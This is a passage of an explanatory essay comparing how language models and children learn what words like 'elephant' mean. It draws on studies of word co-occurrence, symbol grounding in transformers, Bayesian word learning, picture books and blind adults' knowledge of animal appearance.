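Up to the final word, the two texts contain the same words the same number of times, so a learner that ignores order must make the same prediction for both. If the texts are equally common, its best prediction gives "elephant" and "mouse" a probability of 0.5 each, for a surprisal of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that tracks who frightened whom might give the right word a probability of 0.95, for a surprisal of 0.05. The opening sentences would also add the same counts to the M* table, so word2vec could not learn the difference from any amount of such text.

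Negation works in a similar way. "The elephant had eaten, so it was" calls for a word like "full", while "The elephant had not eaten, so it was" calls for one like "hungry". In a table of pair counts, "not" is a common word that appears near almost all others, but when a model predicts the next token, "not" can reverse the prediction.

Even when training rewards a model for tracking word order, the model may not learn to do it. Scott and colleagues provide some evidence that order at least affects the vectors a model produces. They compared the vectors for the same word in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and in other reordered pairs. They measured distance on a scale where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction and 2 means they point in opposite directions. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the typical distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for words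 with two unrelated meanings. Some of that 0.22 may reflect the word's position in the sentence rather than whether the cat is chasing or being chased.

### Separate words for the scene and for speech

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model learns anything beyond which words occur together. They trained small models from scratch on CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children in which transcribers also noted what people were doing and what was around them. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn any connection between an elephant in the notes and the spoken word "elephant".

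The researchers tested 100 common nouns, including "elephant". In a typical test, the scene notes mention that a child asked for a new book, the child then says "I love this", and the model predicts the next spoken word. They compared the surprisal of the spoken "book" in this case with its surprisal when the notes mentioned something else, such as a toy. Averaged over ten contexts and 99 replacement words, the difference is the word's grounding information gain:

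G = average of [surprisal with another object in the scene − surprisal with the right object in the scene]

A gain of zero means the scene makes no difference, while a gain of 0.69 means that having the right object in the scene typically doubles the probability of its name.

In the transformers, the gain rose throughout training. To see whether co-occurrence explained it, the researchers counted how many 512-token stretches of the training text contained both tokens for a word. Early in training, these counts explained a growing share of the differences in gain between words. Later that share fell, though the gain kept rising. In an LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has processed into a running summary, the gains stayed small and followed the counts more and more closely.

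Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence cannot fully account for what the transformers learned. This is right for the direct counts they used, but the M* results show that two words can become linked through shared neighbours without ever appearing together, and Wu and colleagues did not measure such indirect evidence. The later learning may still rely on co-occurrence statistics other than how often a word's own two tokens appear together.

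The stronger evidence that the model does more than count which words occur together comes from inside the network. In the 12-layer transformer, certain attention heads, mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from the object in the scene to the position just before its spoken name. Switching them off late in training raised the average surprisal of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62, cutting its typical probability by more than half. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference. These heads use what is in the present scene rather than which words usually go together.

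The term "grounding" needs care in the CHILDES experiment, because the scene consists of words that a transcriber typed, so the model connects one set of symbols to another. Wu and colleagues accept that "symbol binding" is a natural way to view this. They also ran a version with photographs, which a separate network trained only on images had converted into vectors. For the mismatched cases, they used an image generator to paint over the object. The gain was smaller but followed the same course, and switching off the corresponding heads again did damage. "Grounding" fits the photograph version better, because there the model connects the word "elephant" to how elephants look, though only through still pictures.

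### Ninety-two sentences about living things

The order in which a model learns distinctions is also relevant to the comparison with children. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly". They adapted the sentences from a database of eight living things, including birds, fish, trees and flowers, that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd had used in 1993. The model received the first two words and had to predict the last. These never fully determined the ending, because "robin can", for example, has three correct endings ("fly", "move" and "grow").

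At first, the model used almost nothing but the word just before the gap. It learned that "can" is followed by words like "grow" and "fly", and that "grow" is more common than "sing", whatever the subject. It then began to use the subject, which could affect the prediction only through attention. It separated plants from animals first, then trees from flowers, and finally the oak from the pine.

A formula that Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived for simpler networks accounts for this order. Each distinction in the data has a strength s, which depends on how much of the variation in the sentences it explains. What the network has learned of it at time t is

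a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a₀ − 1)

where a₀ is its small starting value and τ depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped, and it reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a starting value of 0.01, a distinction of strength 4 gets there at about 0.75τ and one of strength 1 at about 2.3τ, roughly three times as late. The formula does not strictly apply to a transformer, but Jones and McClelland found the same pattern, with stronger distinctions appearing earlier and more steeply.

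Learning in this order also leads the model to overgeneralize. The pine is the only plant in the database without leaves. Partway through training, the model gave "leaves" a rising probability after "pine has" because it had learned about plants in general before it could tell a pine from an oak. The probability later fell. Children go through a similar phase when they attribute legs to animals that have no visible legs.

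Nava and Wyart's analysis of word2vec also predicts that broad categories separate first, so this part of the resemblance to children does not require a transformer. If the order comes from the structure of the data, very different learners could pass through the same stages. Jones and McClelland did not test any children, and people had built the hierarchy into the database. Their model's similarities between the eight words correlated at 0.73, on average, with those in ten large language models, but eight words make only 28 pairs. The task also gave the model little reason to learn where to direct its attention, since each sentence had only one subject.

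### How much of step 1 is right?

Step 1 is the claim that a language model learns about elephants only from which words appear together in text. The part about text is correct for a model in pretraining on text alone, since everything it learns about elephants comes from what people have written. Co-occurrence explains much of how the model's embeddings are arranged, and the CHILDES experiment suggests that it may also explain much of what a model learns early on.

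Word co-occurrence is too narrow a description of what a modern language model does. It accounts for the vector the model starts with for "elephant", but not for the layers that adjust that vector to its context, add stored facts and look up what the prompt has already mentioned. Training also rewards the model for using word order, which counts of word pairs discard.

A defender of step 1 could rightly point out that word order is also a statistic of text, so in a broad sense a model that predicts the next token from all the previous ones has learned a more elaborate form of co-occurrence. But the model can't work by recording how often each sequence occurs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, far more than any corpus could contain. It has to find regularities that carry over to sentences nobody has written, and some of the most useful ones concern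 elephants and what they do, as well as the word "elephant" and its neighbours. Step 1 would be more accurate if it said only that a text-only model learns about elephants from text.

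## How does a child come to know what an elephant is?

In step 2 of the elephant argument, a child learns from the senses, stories and teaching. In practice these overlap, since a child watching an elephant at the zoo usually has an adult nearby talking about it. *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978) describes how much a child who knows a few animal words has to learn when they meet the word "wolf". The child has to register that it is an English word and a common noun, connect it to broader words like "animal" and narrower ones like "Siberian wolf", and learn which things in the world it refers to. Text alone could supply the earlier items, but it is less clear that it could teach which things the word refers to.

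### Grouping animals before naming them

A baby can't say which pictures show elephants, so psychologists measure where it looks. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* (2014) describes the usual procedure. Infants see a series of objects from one category, then a new member of that category next to an object from a different one. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so if they look longer at the object from the other category, they have probably grouped the new member with the earlier objects.

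Infants can group things using very little information. Three-month-olds can distinguish animals from vehicles in displays that show only moving points of light, according to *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* (2014). Somewhat older infants also seem to look beyond an object's outward appearance. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides* (2018), Anderson, Meagher and colleagues gave 58 ten-month-olds objects that looked different outside but had the same insides. The infants grouped the objects together when they had eyes, but not when they had no added features or had plastic spoons on top.

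Brain scans show some of this structure even earlier. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake infants while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and got usable data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. They measured how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of pictures, then tested whether responses to animals were more like responses to other animals than to objects, after allowing for size, elongation, colour and compactness. On a scale where 0 means no such pattern and 1 a perfect one, infants scored 0.20 at two months and 0.55 at nine months, and adults scored 0.66. With pictures like these, infants' looking behaviour does not reveal the distinction until about ten months. The scans show that a two-month-old's brain responds differently to animals and objects, but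 not that the infant expects an elephant to breathe or have parents.

Children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* (2015) describes experiments that recorded the order in which infants touched a set of toys. At 18 months, infants separated animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses. By 30 months, they could do both. Both word2vec and Jones and McClelland's small transformer learned in the same order. The resemblance is only rough, because O'Doherty and colleagues found signs of narrower categories in two-month-olds, alongside the division between animals and objects.

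### Extending a name to the next elephant

When an adult points at an elephant and names it, the child still has to decide what else the name covers. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied this in 1988 with a task that psychologists still use. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name and asks which other objects have that name. Some match the first object in shape, and others match it in colour, texture or size. *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* (2023) explains that children usually choose by shape, a tendency called the shape bias. This helps with elephants, because a plastic toy, a drawing and the animal at the zoo have roughly the same shape but very different sizes and textures.

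Children seem to acquire this rule from the words they already know. The bias appears by about the age of two, and most early nouns name solid objects that belong together by shape, such as balls and spoons. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children’s Exploration of Solid Objects* (2022) cites training studies in which children's vocabulary affected whether they developed the bias, and notes that children with unusual vocabularies do not show it. Experimenters have also taught infants to extend names to objects with the same function. *Beyond the Shape of Things* (2021) suggests that infants start with shape because they can see it at once, but must handle an object or watch someone use it to discover its function. If children do learn the bias from their vocabulary, their first few dozen nouns make later ones easier to learn, and a three-year-old who seems to learn "elephant" from a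 single example is relying on many earlier lessons about other words.

### What one encounter leaves behind

Carey and Bartlett's best-known experiment tested how much children learn from hearing a word once. An adult asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch the "chromium" tray, not the blue one. The only other tray was olive green, so the children could work out which one the adult meant. Carey and Bartlett called this quick first guess at a word's meaning "fast mapping". *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011) reviews later experiments, which found that two-year-olds can learn as much from such indirect hints as from an adult directly naming an object.

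The children in the original experiment remembered something about the meaning of "chromium" more than a week later, and the study is often cited as proof of how quickly children learn. But Swingley (2010) points out that fewer than one in ten of the three-year-olds seemed to have linked the word to olive green. Both results can be true if children remembered only part of the meaning, such as that "chromium" is a colour. Similarly, a child who hears "elephant" once may remember only that it is an animal.

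### Why three Dalmatians teach more than one

A single example is also ambiguous in a way that no amount of attention can fix. If someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep", the word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Two more Dalmatians rule out none of these meanings, yet most people would then lean towards "Dalmatian", because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word covered all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, expressed this reasoning as a formula. If the examples are a random sample of the things the word covers, the probability of seeing a set of examples X under a possible meaning h is

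p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))^n

where size(h) is the number of things the meaning covers and n is the number of examples. If any example falls outside the meaning, the probability is zero. The learner multiplies this by a prior, which is how plausible the meaning seemed beforehand, and divides by the total for all the meanings.

Suppose the categories "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, and the learner starts by giving them prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 as the meaning of "fep". For each Dalmatian the learner hears called a fep, each category's score is divided by its size. After one Dalmatian, the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05, so "dog" leads with 55 per cent, followed by "Dalmatian" with 36 and "animal" with 9. After three, the scores are 0.2, 0.075 and 0.003, and "Dalmatian" leads with 72 per cent. A poodle is a fep only if the word means "dog" or "animal",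 so the chance that it is one falls from 64 to 28 per cent.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 adults and on groups of 36 children aged three and four. The participants helped Mr Frog, a puppet who spoke another language, find the other things with the same name as his examples. The table compares the calculation above, which uses invented priors, with how often people extended the word. The experimental results are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the children's version used terriers instead of Dalmatians.

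| Examples of "fep" | Other breeds of dog: calculated | Adults | Children | Other animals: calculated | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 64% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 9% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians | 28% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 100% | 91% | 75% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The close match with adults depends partly on the choice of priors, but the drop between one Dalmatian and three follows from the formula whatever the priors are. Children extended the word from a single example much less readily than adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults' preference for meanings at the level of "dog" may come from long experience of how people use words.

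The children in the table heard the new word three times in every condition. When there was only one example, the experimenter picked it up and named it three times. A learner that only recorded how often "fep" co-occurred with the features of dogs, or of Dalmatians, would therefore have had the same record whether it saw one animal or three. But the children narrowed the word's meaning only when they saw three separate animals. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that children count examples of a kind, and not just pairings of a word with what they see.

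The same reasoning could mislead a child who has seen only three elephants, all African ones with enormous ears, into thinking that the word "elephant" excludes Asian elephants.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, accepts that more examples narrow the meaning but doubts that people calculate anything like these probabilities. The formula gives the same result whether the three Dalmatians appear together or one after another. But when Caplan reanalysed a large set of earlier experiments, people extended words more broadly after seeing the examples one at a time. Another experiment found no significant difference between three and six examples shown in sequence, whereas in the calculation above, three more Dalmatians would cut the chance that a poodle is a fep from 28 per cent to about 5 per cent.

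Caplan proposes instead that a learner forms one rough idea from the most noticeable features of the first examples and revises it only when necessary. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, their spots are hard to miss, so spots become part of the idea. After seeing a single Dalmatian, the learner may store only the features common to dogs, and later Dalmatians fit that idea well enough that the learner doesn't need to revise it. This explains the effect of timing, which Xu and Tenenbaum's formula does not. But Xu and Tenenbaum meant the formula to describe what a good learner should conclude, not the mental steps a child takes to get there, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

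### Animals in picture books

Many children meet elephants in books long before they see a real one, and the elephants in those books may wear clothes and talk. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* (2018) cites an analysis of 1,064 modern picture books, which concluded that such books typically portray animals and their habitats inaccurately.

Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014), in *Do cavies talk?*, tested the effect on children's beliefs by making books about three animals that few children know: cavies (a kind of rodent), oxpeckers and handfish. In the first study, 70 children aged three to five heard books with realistic drawings. Half heard a factual text, and the others heard one in which, for example, a mother cavy tucks her babies into bed and reassures them. A second experimenter, who claimed to know nothing about the animal, then showed the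 child a photograph of a real one and asked for help with yes-or-no questions.

The children got 90 per cent of the questions right when the book had given the answer and 54 per cent when it had not, which is close to what they would get by guessing. They learned the facts about as well from the text with human-like animals as from the factual text, but five-year-olds who had heard the text with human-like animals were more likely to give real animals human traits. They said no 40 per cent of the time when asked whether real cavies talk or real handfish feel proud, compared with 63 per cent for those who had heard the factual text.

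The second study, with 72 children, used drawings of animals in clothes. With a factual text, five-year-olds rejected human traits in real animals 56 per cent of the time, about as often as children who had read no book (50 per cent). When the text also described the animals behaving like people, the figure was 29 per cent. The difference from the no-book group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Combining fanciful pictures and text also interfered with learning facts. Three-year-olds got 75 per cent of the factual questions right, compared with 90 per cent when only the pictures were fanciful.

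The children were therefore misled mainly by the words, and very little by clothes alone. A language model can read the same sentences about talking animals.

Children also learn words from being read to. *The Effects of Shared Storybook Reading on Word Learning* (Flack, Field and Horst, 2018) combined 38 studies in which adults read to a total of 2,455 children. In each study, children heard a word and chose the matching picture from four. On average they learned about three new words, or 45 per cent of those tested. In the studies that recorded how often each word was repeated, children heard it about six times.

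The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because Flack and colleagues assumed a starting score of zero in studies with invented words, whereas a child who guesses will choose the right picture a quarter of the time. Small studies with weak results also seem to have gone unpublished, although Flack and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would lower the average only from 3.0 words to 2.8. Even so, children seem to learn new words more reliably from hearing a story than from reading alone. In an earlier analysis that Flack and colleagues cite, children who read alone learned at most about 15 per cent of the new words.

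### Taking an adult's word for it

Adults who read to a child often also point at pictures, ask questions, and repeat or explain words. They did so in about half of the results that Flack and colleagues combined, and children in these groups learned 1.2 more words on average than those who heard only the text. This was the largest clear effect of how people read, though the comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Whether a teacher or a researcher did the reading made no detectable difference.

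Adults contribute largely by helping children work out what a word refers to. Xu and Tenenbaum describe experiments by Dare Baldwin in which an adult looked into a bucket and named what was inside while the child was looking at something else. By 18 months, children followed the adult's gaze and attached the name to the object in the bucket. If they had linked the word to whatever they saw when they heard it, they would have chosen the wrong object. In a study by Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton, an adult said they were going to "glip" a doll, did one thing and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action. Researchers disagree about whether young children reason about what the speaker intends or simply attend to whatever the speaker makes noticeable.

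Parents can also tell children things they couldn't learn from a visit to the zoo. Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig argued in 2006 that children depend on other people's testimony for much of what they cannot observe, such as the shape of the earth or the role of the brain in thinking. A child would also rely on testimony to learn how long elephants live and that they once had woolly relatives.

A single general statement, such as "elephants have trunks", can replace many observations, because a child who accepts it can apply it to every elephant without having seen one. Linguists call such statements generics, meaning that they make a claim about a kind of thing without giving a number. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has pointed out that whether people accept a generic depends only loosely on how common the trait is. People accept that ducks lay eggs, although only adult females do, and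 that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although very few do. The psychologist Susan Gelman has argued that generics encourage children to think of a category as a kind whose members share a deeper nature.

A language model's training text contains "elephants have trunks" far more times than any child hears it. But the child hears it from a particular person, who is often looking at or pointing to what they are describing and can answer the child's next question.

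Children may also have an advantage because they can choose what to learn about, for example by pointing at an animal and waiting for an adult to name it. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (2025) tested this with children aged 20 to 23 months. Some children used an eye tracker to select which object on a screen the experimenters would name. Others heard the names in a random order, or in the order that another child had chosen. The children who chose for themselves did not learn the words better. However, they could choose only among objects on a screen, so the result may not apply when a child asks about something that has caught their interest.

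### Children count too

Children also learn from the kind of statistics described for machines in step 1. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of synthetic speech made from four invented three-syllable words, with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next one. After a word, any of the other three could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of one in three. Afterwards the infants listened longer to sequences that broke this pattern than to the invented words, which showed that they could tell the two apart. They had learned how likely one syllable was to follow another, which is a very small version of what a language model learns in pretraining.

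A child can use similar counting to connect words to things. Suppose a child hears "elephant" and "bucket" while looking at an elephant and a bucket, and later hears "elephant" and "tree" while looking at an elephant and a tree. Neither scene alone shows which word goes with which object, but only the elephant was present both times the child heard "elephant".

Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested whether infants can learn which word goes with which object from how often the two occur together. They showed 55 infants, aged 12 or 14 months, 30 slides of four seconds each. Each slide had two unfamiliar shapes and came with two made-up words, and nothing indicated which word belonged to which shape. Over the session, each of the six words occurred 10 times with its own shape and about twice with each of the others. On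 the M* measure from word2vec, which compares co-occurrence with chance, the right pairs score 1 and the wrong ones about −0.5.

The training took less than four minutes. When the infants then heard one word and saw two shapes, 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the right one. They reliably preferred the right shape for four of the six words. An infant can therefore learn from co-occurrence, though in this case the co-occurrence was between words and objects.

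Researchers disagree about how learners solve such a task. On one account, learners keep a running record of how strongly each word goes with each object, and the correct pairings gradually become the strongest. On the other, called propose-but-verify, they make a single guess about each word, keep it if the next scene fits and replace it if not. *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* supports the second account. It reports that learners did not remember alternative meanings or the details of earlier scenes. In other experiments, people who had guessed wrong about a word did no better than chance the next time they heard it, as if they had kept no record of the other objects.

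Later evidence suggests that people remember more than a single guess about what a word means. In *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) describe a study in which people failed to learn some words in training but learned them faster than new words when they trained again, so partial knowledge must have survived. In another experiment, people who clicked on the right object still glanced at wrong ones that had often appeared with the word. The researchers favour a mixed account, in which associations build up gradually while explicit guesses direct attention. The evidence on young children is divided. Some studies suggest that they keep only one guess per word, while other researchers think that gradual, unconscious learning is more common in children than in adults.

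It is also uncertain how much children learn this way outside the laboratory. Most experiments use a few words and simple scenes, and few test whether people remember the words later. Smith, Suanda and Yu, two of whom are founders of the field, point to gaps in the evidence in *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*. Real scenes may be less confusing to an infant than they seem to an adult, because one close object often takes up much of the infant's view. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) notes that this allows an infant to learn a word in one go when the adult is naming that large, central object. If the adult is naming something else, the infant may form the wrong link and need later scenes to correct it.

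### What do children start with?

None of these routes would work for a learner with no expectations. Xu and Tenenbaum show why with their formula. If a learner treated every collection of objects as an equally plausible meaning, the best meaning for "elephant" would always be the smallest collection that fits. That collection is the elephants the learner had already seen, so no new animal would count as an elephant. Every learner, human or machine, therefore needs some bias towards certain meanings, and psychologists disagree about what this bias consists of in children and where it comes from.

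Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, the same Carey who introduced fast mapping, argue that evolution supplies much of it. They think infants begin with a few specialised systems, called core knowledge, for representing things such as objects, agents and number. Infants only a few months old look longer at events in which a solid object seems to pass through another or a hidden one seems to vanish, as if they expected otherwise. A child with these systems would see an elephant as a single, solid thing that acts on its own before learning anything about elephants. Carey argues that children later build concepts that go beyond these systems, partly with the help of language.

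The opposing view is that general-purpose learning can explain most word learning if the input is good enough. Samuelson and McMurray, in *What does it take to learn a word* (2017), argue that earlier theories relied on built-in constraints specific to language because they underestimated how much structure children see and hear. The shape bias supports this view, since it looks like a built-in rule but seems to depend on the words a child already knows.

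The brain scans of two-month-olds don't settle whether infants learn visual categories or are born with them. O'Doherty and colleagues found that an artificial neural network for vision grouped the pictures in ways that resembled the infants' brain responses, and concluded that the statistics of visual input are enough to learn the relevant features. This shows only that infants could have learned their categories. They have seen a lot by two months, and too little is known about newborns to say what they could distinguish at birth. The order of development also fits neither view neatly. A region on the side of the brain that helps adults recognise objects was still very immature at two months, while areas that usually come later in visual processing already distinguished categories.

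Researchers can test indirectly how much a learner needs at the start. For example, they can train a model on video recorded from a child's viewpoint, or teach toddlers extra nouns and see whether a shape bias develops. But they can't raise a baby without solid objects to find out whether it would still expect objects to be solid.

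## How much can people learn about elephants from language alone?

Researchers can't raise a child on language alone, but they can study people who grow up without sight. These people probably hear about elephants as often as anyone else. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that blind children hear largely the same language as sighted children. Few blind people have touched an elephant, so most of what they know about how one looks must come from what other people say and write. Comparing them with sighted people gives a rough measure of what sight adds.

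The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is, and that someone blind who was told that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean the way a marigold feels. Locke was wrong about the second point. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can perceive it. Blind adults also know that red is more like orange than like blue.

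### Sorting thirty animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what blind people know about particular animals. They compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted adults did some of the tasks online and supplied reference answers. The participants worked only from the animals' names, on cards in Braille or print. In the main task, they sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

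For each of the 435 possible pairs of the 30 animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put the two animals in the same pile. They measured how well the blind and sighted groups agreed about which pairs were most alike, on a scale where 1 means both groups ranked the pairs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Agreement was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

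These figures compare group averages, but individuals varied a lot. When the researchers compared each person's piles with the sighted group's average, the typical blind participant scored 0.46 for shape, 0.44 for texture and 0.12 for colour. The typical sighted participant scored 0.60, 0.74 and 0.53. The difference for shape was small enough to be due to chance, but the differences for texture and colour were not.

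The groups also agreed on much about elephants. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos, and both groups ranked elephants above bears and cows. But only the sighted participants consistently ranked giraffes as taller than elephants, and only they grouped the elephant with the hippo, the rhino and the pig when sorting by skin. In another task, participants chose skin, scales, feathers or fur for each animal. Thirty per cent of the blind participants chose fur for elephants, while more than 95 per cent of the sighted participants chose skin.

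### The feature that is easiest to describe

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how blind people had learned what they knew. If blind people had learned it by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to put into words.

To find out which feature was easiest to describe, the researchers asked the sighted participants to label their piles. They scored the labels with an index that is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen labels match. Colour was by far the easiest. Nearly everyone used the same few words for the colour piles, such as "grey" for the one with the elephant, rhino, hippo, dolphin, shark and pigeon. Labels for the shape piles were long and varied, and often mentioned features, such as four legs, that applied to several piles.

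| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sighted piles: match with evolutionary relatedness | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Blind piles: match with evolutionary relatedness | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The groups agreed least about colour, the easiest feature to describe, and most about shape, the hardest. We would expect the opposite if people learned these features from descriptions.

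Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers without hearing anyone describe one. The same reasoning reveals little about colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but not closely related. In the table, the sighted group's colour piles show almost no correlation with how closely related the animals are, while the blind group's show a weak one, perhaps because some blind participants sorted by kind when they did not know the colour.

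The participants' mistakes support this account. Most land mammals have fur, so a person who knows only that an elephant is a land mammal should guess fur. None of the groups had much trouble with birds, and 90 per cent of the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers. Blind participants were more likely than sighted ones to say that sharks have scales (55 against 20 per cent), as a person would guess from knowing that a shark is a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

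In another task, participants were given three animals and chose the one whose shape differed most from the others. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of the sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Among the blind participants, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

Locke's writings suggest another explanation for the colour result. A blind person has felt round and long things, so they can relate a description of an elephant's trunk to something they have experienced, whereas "grey" is connected only to other words. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. It would explain why colour is hard for blind people to learn, but not why they think elephants have fur or single out the giraffe. Both explanations could be partly right.

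### White elephants

The study led to an exchange of letters about whether blind people might be learning from word statistics instead. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, used word vectors of the word2vec type to measure how close the animals' names were to one another. The distances partly matched how blind and sighted people had sorted the animals, and they matched better for shape than for colour. Lewis and colleagues also asked how blind people know that an ostrich is a bird in the first place, and showed that the vectors contain much of this information too. Nava and Wyart's later work explains why, since words for closely related kinds tend to occur together more often.

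Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that they had never doubted that language was important and were asking how people learn from it. They pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the vectors. The vectors also led to mistakes that no participant made, such as that goldfish have feathers.

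A second letter, *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), challenged the argument about colour. Kim and colleagues had assumed that if a feature is easy to describe, people will describe it. Ostarek and colleagues checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour people mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. Only a quarter of all mentions of an animal's colour gave the usual colour.

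The elephant is one of the 23. In the subtitles, "elephant" appears with "white", "pink" and "blue" more often than with "grey". The popular version of the elephant argument, that a model learns elephants are grey because the two words often appear together, is therefore wrong about the statistics, at least for this kind of text. People rarely mention what their listeners already know, so they have little reason to call an elephant grey.

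Other researchers have found the same habit in ordinary conversation. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* analysed nearly 5,000 adjective-noun pairs, such as "purple carrot", using people's ratings of how typical each combination was. Adults talking to adults, parents talking to children and children themselves all used adjectives mainly for unusual features. Parents of very young children mentioned typical features slightly more often than parents of older ones did, which gives the youngest listeners a little more help in learning what is typical.

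This evidence weakens the argument from colour. Blind people may disagree about animal colours because the descriptions they hear are rare and misleading, not because they make little use of them. But the evidence also counts against the idea that blind people only track which words occur together. In *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* (2019), Kim and colleagues noted that blind participants who named an animal's colour were more likely to give the usual one than an unusual one. If the participants had relied on word counts like those from the subtitles, they would have called elephants white.

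A listener can judge the usual colour of elephants better than word counts allow by considering why someone mentioned a colour. *Remarkable Features* (2023) describes how people mention what is remarkable and leave the rest unsaid. If so, "Look, a white elephant!" is evidence that elephants are usually some other colour. Counting also gives equal weight to "a pink elephant", which may refer to a cartoon, and "elephants are grey", which is a claim about elephants in general.

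Text contains enough information to work out what is typical, but simple methods have trouble extracting it. In the study of adjectives and nouns, neither word2vec nor BERT, an early language model from Google, was good at telling typical combinations from unusual ones, but the much larger GPT-3 succeeded. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person could read, so its success doesn't show that a blind person could learn what is typical in the same way.

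### How much of the disagreement is real?

Part of the dispute is about what to call the learning. Ostarek and colleagues objected that people cannot infer an animal's appearance from its kind until they have learned about kinds, probably through language. Kim and colleagues accept that blind people may learn about kinds this way. Word statistics and inference could then be two stages of one process, in which people learn from language that an elephant is a mammal and then infer what it looks like.

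Inference and statistics are also less distinct than they sound. In the invented language with five words, compressing the counts created a relation between "elephant" and "rhino" that the counts for that pair did not contain. In a real language, the vector for an unfamiliar bird's name could similarly end up near the vector for "feathers" because the name shares neighbours with the names of other birds. This has much the same effect as reasoning "it is a bird, so it has feathers". Either process could lead to the choice of the giraffe as the odd one out.

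*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found this kind of indirect learning for associations such as red with "hot" and blue with "cold", which many people blind from birth share. Word vectors predicted the answers of both blind and sighted people. The vectors had learned the associations mostly from words with shared neighbours, not from colours and adjectives that appeared side by side. Vectors trained on fiction predicted people's answers better than GPT-4 did.

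Some evidence also suggests that blind people rely on word statistics more than sighted people do. In *Embodied language of emotions*, participants linked emotions with parts of the body. Their answers correlated with a model based on Italian word statistics at 0.38 for people blind from birth and 0.29 for sighted people. Both correlations are low, so most of the variation came from something else. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, reanalysed an experiment in which people decided whether a sound was a real word. Word statistics predicted early-blind people's responses better than sighted people's.

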